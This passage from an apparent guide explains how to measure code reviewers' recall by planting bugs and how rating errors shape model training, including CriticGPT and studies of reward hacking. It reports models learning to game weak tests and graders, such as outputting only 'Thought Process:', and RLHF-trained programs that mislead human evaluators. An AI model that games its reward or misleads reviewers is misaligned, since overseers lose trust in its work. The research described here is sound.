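A team can measure what share of bugs its reviewers catch by planting known bugs in the code and counting how many the reviewers report. Gerald Weinberg described the idea in 1970 as a way to train and motivate programmers, borrowing it from a radar system that used it to keep operators alert. The result applies only to the planted bugs, though, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that model reviewers missed three times as many real bugs as simple planted ones in the same hardware designs.

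### How to run the test

The tester starts with code changes that resemble what the reviewers normally see. To measure review of a coding agent's work, these would be recent pull requests from that agent that the team believes are correct. The tester plants a bug in some of them and leaves the rest unchanged.

Each planted bug has to change what the program does. To confirm this, the tester writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version, and keeps it from the reviewers. The tester also runs the project's ordinary tests and drops any bug they catch, because in normal work a failed test would have revealed it. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), an experiment on how coding agents repair bugs, the researcher wrote a scoring rule for each planted bug in advance and checked that it found the bug in the pull request but not in the earlier code. Five of the 30 pull requests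 had two or three bugs each, in separate files so that a single edit couldn't fix two by accident.

Reviewers should also see some changes without bugs, so that the test can measure false alarms. *Fixed or Deleted?* had five of these clean changes, which is too few to show much. A reviewer who raises no false alarms on five clean changes could still have a true false-alarm rate of 40%. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, has 450 buggy and 50 clean pull requests in each language, and the right response to a clean one is "No comment".

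Both collections also contain a far higher share of buggy changes than most teams would see, so precision measured on them would be too high. It is better to report the share of clean changes that a reviewer wrongly flags, then calculate precision for a realistic mix of buggy and clean changes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 34.7% of the model reviewers' rejections would be mistaken if 10% of programs were faulty. With a different set of labels for which programs were correct, the figure rose to 59.2%. Someone therefore has to check the apparent false alarms, since some may be real bugs in code that the tester thought was clean.

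A report should count as a catch only if it points to the right place and explains what goes wrong. In Mahmud's test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Scoring only the verdicts would make its recall look almost twice as high. Scorers also shouldn't know whose report they are reading.

### Mutation operators

The cheapest planted bugs come from mutation tools, which make small edits according to rules called mutation operators. Each altered program is a mutant. Here is the vacation function from earlier with its flaw repaired:

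```python
def take_vacation(employee, days):
    if days <= 0 or days > employee.days_left:
        raise ValueError("invalid number of days")
    employee.days_left -= days
```

Common operators would produce mutants like these:

| Operator | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a comparison | `>` becomes `>=` | Nobody can use their last day |
| Replace a logical operator | `or` becomes `and` | The check no longer stops anyone |
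| Replace an arithmetic operator | `-=` becomes `+=` | Taking vacation adds days |
| Replace a constant | `0` becomes `1` | Nobody can take a single day |
| Delete a statement | The last line disappears | Vacation is free |
| Fix a condition | `days <= 0` becomes `False` | A negative request adds days |

The last mutant restores the original flaw. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad list 31 operators for Java, including some that change the number of arguments in a call or swap one method for a compatible one.

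A tool can make thousands of mutants with little effort, but some of them are not bugs. An example in the course notes *Lecture 2* looks like this in Python:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Changing `<` to `<=` affects the comparison only when the two numbers are equal, and the function then returns the same value either way. This is an equivalent mutant, which no reviewer could correctly report as a functional bug. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites studies that put the share of equivalent mutants between 4% and 39%. If reviewers find eight of 20 mutants, their recall seems to be 40%. But if eight of the others are equivalent, only 12 of the mutants are bugs, and the reviewers' recall is 67%.

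No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so a person has to check any mutants that no test detects. Bugs that are presumed to be real need the same check. Mahmud found that six supposedly buggy hardware designs failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had seemed to miss in the original 120 designs.

### Whether mutants resemble real bugs

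Most of the evidence comes from research on tests. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java projects, along with the tests that exposed them. For 73% of the bugs, adding such a test to the project's other tests also caught additional mutants, which suggests that those bugs and mutants cause similar failures.

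For the other 95 bugs, the added tests caught no additional mutants. Better operators could have helped with 32 of them, but the researchers saw no obvious operator for the remaining 63. One of the 32 was essentially this:

```python
dot = namespace.find(".")    # should be rfind
```

`find` returns the position of the first dot and `rfind` the position of the last. Standard mutation operators don't swap library functions with similar names, although people and models confuse pairs such as `commonprefix` and `commonpath`.

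Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger test suites catch more mutants and more real bugs because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the link between catching mutants and catching real bugs was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. However, suites that caught the most mutants found significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Programmers can therefore use mutants to find where to improve their tests, but the share of mutants caught is a poor estimate of the share of real bugs caught, which is what a team measuring its reviewers wants to know.

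Gay and Salahirad altered only the lines that programmers had changed to fix a real bug, which gave the mutants a better chance of resembling that bug. Even so, only about 10% of 32,002 mutants made the same tests fail for the same reasons as the real bug. About half of the 144 bugs had at least one such mutant.

These studies compare bugs by the tests they fail, but reviewers read the code, where two bugs that fail the same test can look very different. A `+=` in a function that should subtract days stands out more than a missing line. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few algorithmic ones.

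Mahmud's comparison is closer to code review. Each of 42 hardware designs had one version with a real mistake by a code-writing model and another with a single mutation. Twelve models reviewed each version without running it. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutation in nine of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that mutations are easier to spot because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code written to look right. The gap may be larger or smaller for people, but mutations should stand out to them for the same reason.

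Google uses mutants in code review to find gaps in tests. Its system alters a line in the change under review and runs the tests. If they all pass, the surviving mutant can appear as a review comment, and the author decides whether to add a test. For the vacation function, a mutant with `>=` would survive if no test requested exactly the number of days left. Records of almost 15 million mutants suggest that developers who see them write more and better tests. Past fixes of serious bugs also suggest that mutants would have revealed a missing test when the bugs were introduced. This is good evidence for showing mutants to developers, but it doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers find by reading.

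### Bugs written by people and models

A person can plant faults that no simple mutation operator would make, such as a permission check for the wrong action. Each bug takes an expert's time, and the expert decides what counts as realistic. Braz and colleagues used hand-planted flaws in their experiments, and OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Experts may make their bugs too subtle. Papadakis and colleagues cite work by Andrews and colleagues on a C program, in which hand-planted faults were much harder for tests to detect than real ones. Hand-planted bugs could therefore make reviewers look worse than they are, while mutants could make them look better.

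Models can write more varied bugs than mutation tools, and for much less money than experts. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written and rule-based mutants with 851 real Java bugs. Model-written mutants matched 76% of the bugs and rule-based ones 44%, on a measure based on whether tests that expose a real bug also catch the mutants. But only 76% of GPT-4o's mutants compiled, compared with 98% of those from a leading rule-based tool. About 8% of GPT-4o's mutants were duplicates, and 3% were equivalent, meaning they didn't change the program's behavior. Testers can automatically discard code that doesn't compile, so the low compile rate matters less than it seems.

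The instructions to the model also matter. *Tricky²* (2026) told models to insert exactly one bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting alone, and record where the bug was. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) had a model write only the lines to change, which helped avoid overly simple bugs and unchanged programs.

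*BuggyMLE* (2026) grades model-written bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. Bugs with the lowest grade are plain sabotage with an invented comment to justify it. Those with the highest grades look like honest mistakes, such as this one:

```python
ranks = scores.argsort()    # should be scores.argsort().argsort()
```

For the scores 30, 10 and 20, the ranks counted from zero are 2, 0 and 1. Calling `argsort` once gives 1, 2 and 0, the positions of the lowest, middle and highest scores. The code runs, and its output looks like a list of ranks.

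### Putting real bugs back

The tester can also reintroduce a real bug by undoing its fix. The bug is realistic, but preparing it takes work. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and had 357 left after discarding those they couldn't compile, reproduce with a test or separate from unrelated edits.

How the tester presents the bug can make it much easier to find. Undoing the vacation fix produces this change:

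```diff
 def take_vacation(employee, days):
-    if days <= 0 or days > employee.days_left:
+    if days > employee.days_left:
```

A reviewer who sees a change that removes a check will immediately ask why. The original function's reviewer saw only new code and had to notice that the check was missing. The tester should therefore show the change that first introduced the bug, as Yang and colleagues did in their test of model reviewers, or make the faulty function part of a new feature.

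Another source is incomplete fixes, where a programmer repairs one route to a vulnerability and someone later finds that a related route is still open. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) takes such cases from project histories and restores the code to its state after the incomplete fix. The benchmark also pairs 50 harmless changes with its vulnerable ones, so a reviewer can't do well just by being suspicious of security-related code.

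The most realistic bugs for testing reviewers of model-written code are those that models made by accident. *Tricky²* uses planted bugs because its researchers considered it infeasible to collect enough accidental ones, partly because few records show which code came from a model. A company that runs its own coding agents should find accidental bugs easier to collect. It can look for agent changes that passed the usual tests but later needed a bug fix, then show the original changes to reviewers who haven't seen them.

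### Vulnerabilities found in operation

Many companies keep records of vulnerabilities found in their products. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used Airbnb's records to test model reviewers. The vulnerabilities came from outsiders reporting through a reward programme, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. Each had a confirmed report and a fix in the code. A tester can check each case because a confirmed vulnerability must have been present just before its fix and absent just after it.

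The researchers built two tests. In one, the reviewer saw the pull request that had introduced the vulnerability. A model proposed the likely pull request by working backwards from the fix, and a security engineer checked it by hand. The researchers left out vulnerabilities that took several changes to create, such as when one change added unsafe code that was switched off and another switched it on, which left 40 cases. In the other test, the reviewer searched the repository as it stood before the fix. This didn't require finding the original pull request, so a model could check the cases, and 49 passed.

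The reviewing models weren't told whether the code contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 then compared their findings with the original report and decided whether acting on them would have largely solved the problem. The table shows the share of vulnerabilities found, with 95% intervals.

| Model | In the pull request | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38–67%) | 61.2% (47–74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20–48%) | 71.4% (58–82%) |
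| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9–32%) | 36.7% (25–51%) |

The instructions differed between the two tests, which probably explains part of the gap between the columns. For pull requests, they told models to risk missing a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests is too large for that.

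These vulnerabilities include kinds that a mutation tool would be unlikely to create. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported nothing and opened no files. These were mostly tiny changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit to a parameter, which can remove protection without looking dangerous. All three models consistently missed leaks of data meant only for internal use, because nothing in the code marked the data as sensitive.

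Scoring against one known vulnerability can make a useful review look like a failure. In one repository, Sonnet 4.6 missed the route that leaked private messages but reported missing permission checks on five related routes. The researchers counted this as a miss, although the other reports may have been right. For the same reason, they didn't count unmatched findings as false alarms, so the study measures only recall. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have favoured it, and each model reviewed each case only once.

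The records contain only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found. If the ones still hidden are harder to find, recall across all vulnerabilities is lower than the figures in the table. A company could test people with the same cases if they didn't work on the fixes and can't look up the reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a team plants 20 bugs in a set of changes. The reviewers find eight of them and 12 native bugs, meaning bugs that were already there. Recall on the planted bugs is 8/20, or 40%.

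With so few bugs, the true figure could be quite different. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of planted bugs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here the centre is 41.6% and the margin is 19.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If the team had planted 100 bugs and the reviewers had found 40, the interval would run from 31% to 50%. Both calculations assume that each bug is an independent trial. If one person reviewed most of the changes, the result is a weaker measure of the team as a whole.

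The team can also estimate how many native bugs remain. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report from 1977, credits H. D. Mills with this idea and compares it to the methods biologists use to count fish. If the reviewers found the same share of native bugs as of planted ones, then:

```
native bugs = native bugs found × bugs planted / planted bugs found
            = 12 × 20 / 8
            = 30
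```

The reviewers found 12 of the 30, so 18 remain. That number could range from about eight, if recall is 61%, to about 43, if recall is 22%. This range doesn't account for luck in finding the 12. The 1977 report also gives a version of the formula that adds one to the counts, which puts the number of native bugs at 28. This version still works when reviewers find none of the planted bugs, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

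The estimate fails if planted bugs are easier or harder to find than native ones. The team would see the same results in every row of this table:

| Recall on planted bugs | Recall on native bugs | Native bugs that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 8 | 18 |
| 40% | 40% | 18 | 18 |
| 40% | 20% | 48 | 18 |

Even a small difference in recall can make the estimate far too low or too high. Mahmud's models caught 98.2% of the mutants and 94.4% of the real bugs. Estimating from the mutants would have given about nine missed real bugs, but the models missed 28.

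Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) adjust for this by assuming a known ratio between the rates at which planted and native bugs are found. If planted bugs are twice as easy to find, the estimate in the example rises from 30 native bugs to 60. But the team can't measure this ratio without a set of known native bugs.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind the estimate with 408 versions of Pascal programs, each with one planted error. Planted and native errors both ranged from easy to very hard to find, which somewhat supports treating them as similar overall. But the researchers measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed, so the result may not hold for people reading code.

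A team can avoid planting bugs by having two people review the same code separately. The bugs the first reviewer finds take the place of the planted ones, and the formula uses the overlap between the two lists. This tends to underestimate the total because both people find the easy bugs. In the earlier example, each reviewer finds 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones. If there are 50 of each, each person finds 50 bugs, and about 41 of them are on both lists. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61 bugs, but there are actually 100. Planted bugs don't have this problem if they include the same mix of easy and hard bugs as the native ones.

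### What can distort the result

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, just as people in the experiments by Braz and colleagues found more flaws when asked to look for them. A team that wants to measure everyday review should spread a few planted bugs over several weeks of ordinary changes, so that reviewers have little reason to suspect any particular change.

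Putting many bugs in one file saves time but makes the task unrealistic. Khojah and colleagues put four faults and two style problems in one short file. That was reasonable for studying where people looked, but in a test of recall, reviewers would soon learn to expect another bug, or might stop after finding one or two. Bugs can also interfere with each other, as in the Pascal experiment, where a planted error occasionally corrected a native one.

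Planting a bug can leave traces unrelated to the bug itself, such as a different naming style, a comment that no longer matches the code or an unusual submission time. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. The tester can also rewrite a few lines in the clean changes without altering what the code does, so that signs of editing don't reveal which changes are faulty. The tester can then ask someone to guess, from appearance alone, which changes contain planted bugs. If the guesses are much better than chance, the test partly measures how well reviewers spot signs of editing.

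Planted bugs must also stay out of the finished product. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of course notes, cites a standard software engineering guide's caution about inserting faults. The tester should keep a list of every planted bug and automatically block those changes from merging, even if a reviewer approves them.

Reviewers should agree to such tests beforehand, even if they don't know which changes will contain the bugs. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from a university whose researchers had sent them deliberately flawed patches without asking first.

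## Rating code to train a model

A rater's mistake does the most damage when other raters make it too, because training then rewards the bug. In 2024 OpenAI found that its contractors missed many bugs that a critic model caught. In another experiment that year, people approved 48% of a model's faulty programs after it was trained to pass simple checks, up from 30% before. Developers have since replaced much of the human rating of code with tests and model graders, whose errors are even more consistent than people's.

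### From a verdict to a training signal

Suppose the model writes two answers to a request for the `/safedir` function. Answer A uses `abspath` and `startswith`, so it has both holes. Answer B uses `realpath` and `commonpath` and has neither. The rater runs both on a permitted file and on `/etc/passwd`, sees that both work, and prefers A because it is easier to read.

The developer collects many such comparisons and trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

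```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

If 70% of raters prefer A, training pushes the two scores about 0.85 apart in A's favour. The reward model learns only from the code and the ratings. Neither labels A as insecure, so the model learns to score code like A highly.

The developer then trains the coding model on the reward model's scores alone, because having people rate every new answer would cost too much. The raters' preference for A can therefore affect how the model handles file uploads and backups, even if no rater looked at code for those tasks.

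### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Two groups of raters can have the same recall and still train very different models. Suppose half of the faulty answers crash and the other half have a security hole. A group that misses each fault half the time, at random, has 50% recall, and so does a group that always notices crashes but never notices security holes.

| Answer | Approved by first group | Approved by second group |
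|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 50% | 0% |
| Has a security hole | 50% | 100% |
| Sound | 100% | 100% |

When raters make random mistakes, sound code still scores higher on average than faulty code, so training still favours it. When raters consistently miss a security flaw, the insecure code scores as high as the sound code, and it scores higher if it is also shorter and raters slightly prefer short code. Collecting more ratings averages out the random mistakes but not the consistent ones.

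When raters' mistakes are random, the strength of the signal is one minus the share of faulty answers they approve, minus the share of sound answers they reject. If they approve 30% of the faulty answers and reject 10% of the sound ones, the strength is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how far a checker is from random guessing, which scores zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward signals and found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

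Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of repeated errors by training small models to do arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker also approved any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, it answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the approved word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and answered 64.3% of problems correctly.

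Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as usual. It is therefore more dangerous for raters to regularly approve a fault than to regularly reject a sound style. But these experiments used simple sums and no human raters, so they show how the damage can happen, not how often it happens in code.

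For writing other than code, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback increased both the share of answers with the top rating and the frequency of misleading language.

### How OpenAI trained a critic

Raters can't correct a mistake they don't notice, so OpenAI tried giving them a model that points out possible bugs. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critique. The 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

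To train a critic from ratings, someone has to judge its critiques, and a rater who overlooks a bug can't tell whether a critique should have mentioned it. OpenAI solved this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, a procedure it called tampering. One example was a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n    # previously: [[] for _ in range(n)]
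```

The new version returns the same list *n* times, so an item added to one appears in all of them. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had found it in code review. They also ran a critic model on the code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find. OpenAI updated the critic twice along the way.

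The same contractor then ranked their own explanation alongside three model-written critiques. They scored whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or complained about trivial ones. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and trained CriticGPT to earn high scores from it. Critics trained without the altered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

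Longer critiques caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. To control this trade-off, OpenAI generated several critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest total of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A bigger bonus favoured longer critiques.

### How people and critics compared

For the main test, other contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT wrote critiques of code with inserted bugs. These experienced Python programmers spent about 50 minutes on each critique. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates but don't print the percentages. They report that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

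CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs inserted in the same way. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, still beat the contractors. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Contractors also sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of those whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

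The second test used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by accident and an earlier rater had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time, but this doesn't show how many more bugs CriticGPT found. The natural bugs were also easier and less serious than the inserted ones. Because the test used only bugs that raters had noticed, it left out the ones they miss, which do the most harm in training.

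Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and raters preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented or trivial problems. Critiques by unassisted contractors contained the fewest. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and rarely added their own, much like the reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

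CriticGPT's comment on the `/safedir` function shows why someone needs to check a critique even when it is right about the bug. CriticGPT mentioned both the similarly named directory and symbolic links, then suggested applying `commonpath` to the absolute paths or using a more robust method. The `commonpath` suggestion is one of the partial repairs described earlier and fixes only the directory problem. CriticGPT also objected that the function couldn't open files for writing, which the request hadn't mentioned. A rater who trusted the whole critique could give a good score to a repair that still had the link problem and a bad score to a sound function that only reads files. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented problems sometimes led raters to make mistakes.

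### Checking answers that raters called flawless

OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

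The gap suggests that the critic found hundreds of errors that a second human reviewer would usually have missed. But the 24% applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, not to all "flawless" answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted a convincing but wrong critique. The critic had trained on code, but most of these answers weren't code, so the result is weak evidence of how many bugs raters miss.

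The critic made no significant difference in an experiment with harder code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running either, which of two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem passed its tests. OpenAI had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and a single critique usually failed to identify the bug.

McAleese and colleagues list several other limits. The code was short and included no multi-file projects, and inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally. They also didn't train a coding model on the improved ratings to see whether it would write better code. They warn that a critic could add a consistent bias, and the experiments with faulty checkers suggest that such a bias could be worse than the scattered human errors it replaced.

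OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to add critics like CriticGPT to its rating process. CriticGPT is now an old system and is less capable than the Codex reviewer described earlier.

### Training a model to pass people's checks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder to recognise. For the programming task, the researchers trained a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on competition-style problems. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they used tests to imitate raters. Because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the model earned a reward during training whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

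Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct, confident verdicts. A full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether each program was correct.

Training barely changed the share of correct programs, but the share that students approved rose by 14 percentage points. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones, so their recall fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

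The trained model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests. One of its programs passed all the tests that a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. They had fewer obvious faults, such as reading past the end of a list, which students often looked for first.

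When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, more of its programs were correct and wrong approvals rose much less. This supports their explanation that the model had exploited gaps in the reward. But no person rated code during training, so the experiment is partly an example of gaming tests. Its relevance to human ratings depends on how well two easy tests imitate a rater. The two tests' verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between pairs of students. With only ten students, the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant.

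### The dispute over the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in the code behind the study, mainly in its other task, answering questions about long stories. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding convincing.

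When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour in the original result disappeared. The behaviour also disappeared when they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, since human raters can't read everything either, but their paper hadn't mentioned this limit.

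The programming result has less serious but still relevant problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the result is wrong. If the comparison run with the full set of tests had the same limits, the limits alone can't explain why people approved so many more faulty programs after training on two tests. The size of the increase is still doubtful, and it may not apply to today's larger models.

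The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say models in real products have done so after being trained on users' feedback. They dispute whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid raters.

### From raters to tests and model graders

Many developers now use automatic checks to score code during training. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models are trained with a program that checks each answer, for example by running tests, instead of a reward model that predicts human ratings. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI also relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code.

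In a common version of this method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each passing program then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, so training makes the passing programs more probable. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, training reinforces it as much as the correct one.

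A weak test passes the same bug every time, whereas at least some human raters might notice it. The ordinary test suite for `/safedir` described earlier would reward the flawed function on every attempt. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. One group of small models trained with about three tests per task and another with about 105 different ones. An audit of 2,821 apparently wrong passes rewarded by the smaller test set found that 48% were real bugs. The rest mostly reflected quirks of the larger set.

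The weak tests raised the apparent success rate by about eight percentage points, but on new problems the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. The models kept making mistakes they had made before training, but no more often. A repeated error in the reward therefore doesn't always make a model's mistakes more common. But these models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps. The Qwen team's training run, described earlier, shows that a larger model can learn to exploit its tests.

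Model graders can judge qualities that tests don't measure, but a model in training can learn to fool them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the grader tended to approve answers that began with what looked like the start of a reasoning process. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Using several graders helps less than it might seem, because nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent votes.

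A grader that does well on one model's mistakes may do badly on another's. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models wrongly accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. Shen and colleagues found far higher rates with patches that had already passed tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. As a coding model improves, its developer may need a better grader to catch the same share of its mistakes.

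OpenAI makes its training graders strict. Trębacz and colleagues say these graders can raise more false alarms than the reviewer the company offers to customers, because catching mistakes matters more in training. The graders also receive extra information about the task. Their strictness fits the finding that wrong rejections usually do less harm than wrong approvals, but a grader that is too strict could still teach the model to write overly cautious code.

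### What people still judge

People still decide much of what the automatic checks reward. They write requests and tests, or check the ones that models write, and a mistake in either affects every attempt at the task. The engineers who judged a third of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken were doing this kind of review. People also have to judge whether code is easy to maintain, as METR's maintainers did. Developers can use a model grader with written criteria for this, but somebody has to choose the criteria and check that the grader applies them sensibly.

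Some models, including Cursor's completion model, are still trained directly on human verdicts. OpenAI also needs people to confirm what its model reviewers find. Trębacz and colleagues note that they can't use their collection of known bugs to determine whether a new finding is correct without more human input. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people still choose which research results to pursue and whether to deploy a system.

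Developers can also look for gaps in the reward before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and checked which ones passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. This predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, so a team could use it to decide which tests people should fix first.

During training, people can read a sample of the answers that earn high rewards. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who do this can be misled in the same way as raters. A larger sample helps if the model keeps repeating a bug that readers sometimes notice. A reader with an independent 10% chance of spotting the bug in each answer has an 88% chance of spotting it at least once in 20 answers. But a reader who believes that MD5 is a good way to store passwords will approve all 20 answers that use it, so someone who knows about security also needs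 to read the sample.
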